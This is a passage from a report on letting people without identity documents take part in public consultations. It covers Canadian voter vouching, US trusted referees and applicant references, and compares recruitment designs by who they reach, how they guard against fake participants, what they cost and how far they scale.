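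A text costs far less than a local host, but it reaches only people with a phone number. That would be a serious limitation in many countries, since about two in five adults without an ID say they can't buy a SIM card. The discussions were also online and required several hours of free time. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Taiwan Deliberation on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity* describes the participants as Taiwanese citizens, so foreign residents may have been left out even if they received the text.

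### Vouching at a Canadian polling station

Some organisers will still want to check identity, perhaps because their results will bind a government. They can keep the check and add an exception for people who can't pass it. India uses introducers for this, and Canada has a simpler version in which ordinary voters vouch for one another.

Canadians without ID can vote if they declare their identity and address in writing and another voter vouches for them. That voter must know them, be assigned to the same polling station and be able to prove their own identity and address. Each voter can vouch for only one person, with an exception for staff in care homes. Someone who needed vouching for can't vouch for anybody else.

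Under the last two Canadian rules, each dishonest voter can add at most one fake vote, so an attacker who wants 81 fake votes needs 81 accomplices with ID. If voters could vouch for any number of people, one dishonest voter could admit hundreds, and if those people could vouch in turn, the chain could grow to any length. Methods that judge whether an account is real from its connections to friends have no such simple limit.

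The evidence on errors comes mainly from Canada's 2011 federal election, when about 120,000 people, under 1% of those who voted, relied on vouching. Harry Neufeld, a former chief electoral officer of British Columbia, reviewed polling-station records for Elections Canada. In his *Compliance Review* (2013), he estimated that staff made serious errors in 42% of vouching cases, or roughly 50,000. These were failures to follow or record the procedure, and Neufeld did not present them as fraud.

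Parliament ended vouching for identity in 2014, then restored it in 2018. Restoring it seems right, because the response to badly completed forms should be to simplify them and train staff. In an online consultation, software could prevent many of these errors by refusing a second vouch from the same person.

Like India's introducer system, vouching excludes people who don't know the right person, such as someone who has just moved and knows no voter at the same polling station. Stateless people and undocumented migrants can't use it at all, because only citizens can vote. A consultation that uses vouching doesn't have to require citizenship, or require the voucher to live near the person they vouch for.

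### Trusted referees and applicant references

*Digital Identity Guidelines*, the US federal standard for identity proofing, provides for two kinds of helper when someone can't complete the normal process. A trusted referee works for the identity service and is trained and authorized to decide unusual cases. An applicant reference is someone who knows the applicant and can vouch for their identity or circumstances, but doesn't make the decision.

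Vouching and trusted referees can work together. If a man has lost his papers in a fire and is living in a shelter, a shelter worker could confirm who he is and where he is staying. The referee would then decide whether that, along with any surviving records, was enough. A referee could also help someone like Pragya Prasun, who couldn't blink for the bank's camera.

To limit abuse, the standard requires services to have written policies for using referees and to train the referees to weigh the risks. An applicant reference must pass identity proofing at the same level as the applicant or higher. This rule gives investigators a real person to question if the claim proves false, but it excludes people whose friends and relatives have no papers either, though a charity worker or teacher might act as their reference.

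The standard sets rules but doesn't report how often referees accept or reject people. An organiser would need to count both, and have a second referee reassess a sample of applicants without seeing the first referee's decisions. If the two often disagreed, admission would depend partly on which referee an applicant got.

Neither kind of helper is much use to people who are afraid of being identified, because the process still reveals their identity to the service.

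### Comparing the designs

| Design | What people no longer need | Who may still be missing | Protection against fakes | Cost | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location lottery with local hosts | ID, their own device, literacy | Very small groups; people unknown to the host | No applications; one seat per host | Up to about $10,000 per member | About 100 people so far |
| Random text messages | ID, an invitation from someone they know | People without a phone; people who ignore the text | No applications; an attacker needs thousands of numbers | Low per text, plus staff for discussions | A whole country |
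| In-person discussion groups | Their own device or internet connection | People who live far away or can't get time off | Organisers can see who is present | Staff, rooms and interpreters | One place at a time |
| Vouching by a verified person | ID | People with no suitable acquaintance | One vouch each, with no chains | Low, apart from training | A whole country |
| Trusted referee | The standard document or face check | People who fear being named | A trained person decides each case | Staff time for each case | Limited by the number of referees |

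The Global Assembly's method could cost far less per person in a large survey on AI, because much of the expense came from supporting each member through 68 hours of discussion. A host could help several people with a one-hour survey. Suppose 100 hosts each received $500 to find ten people, lend them a tablet and read the questions aloud where necessary. The organiser would hear from 1,000 people for $50,000, or $50 each. A dishonest host would control ten of the 1,000 answers, the same 1% share as one seat in the assembly.
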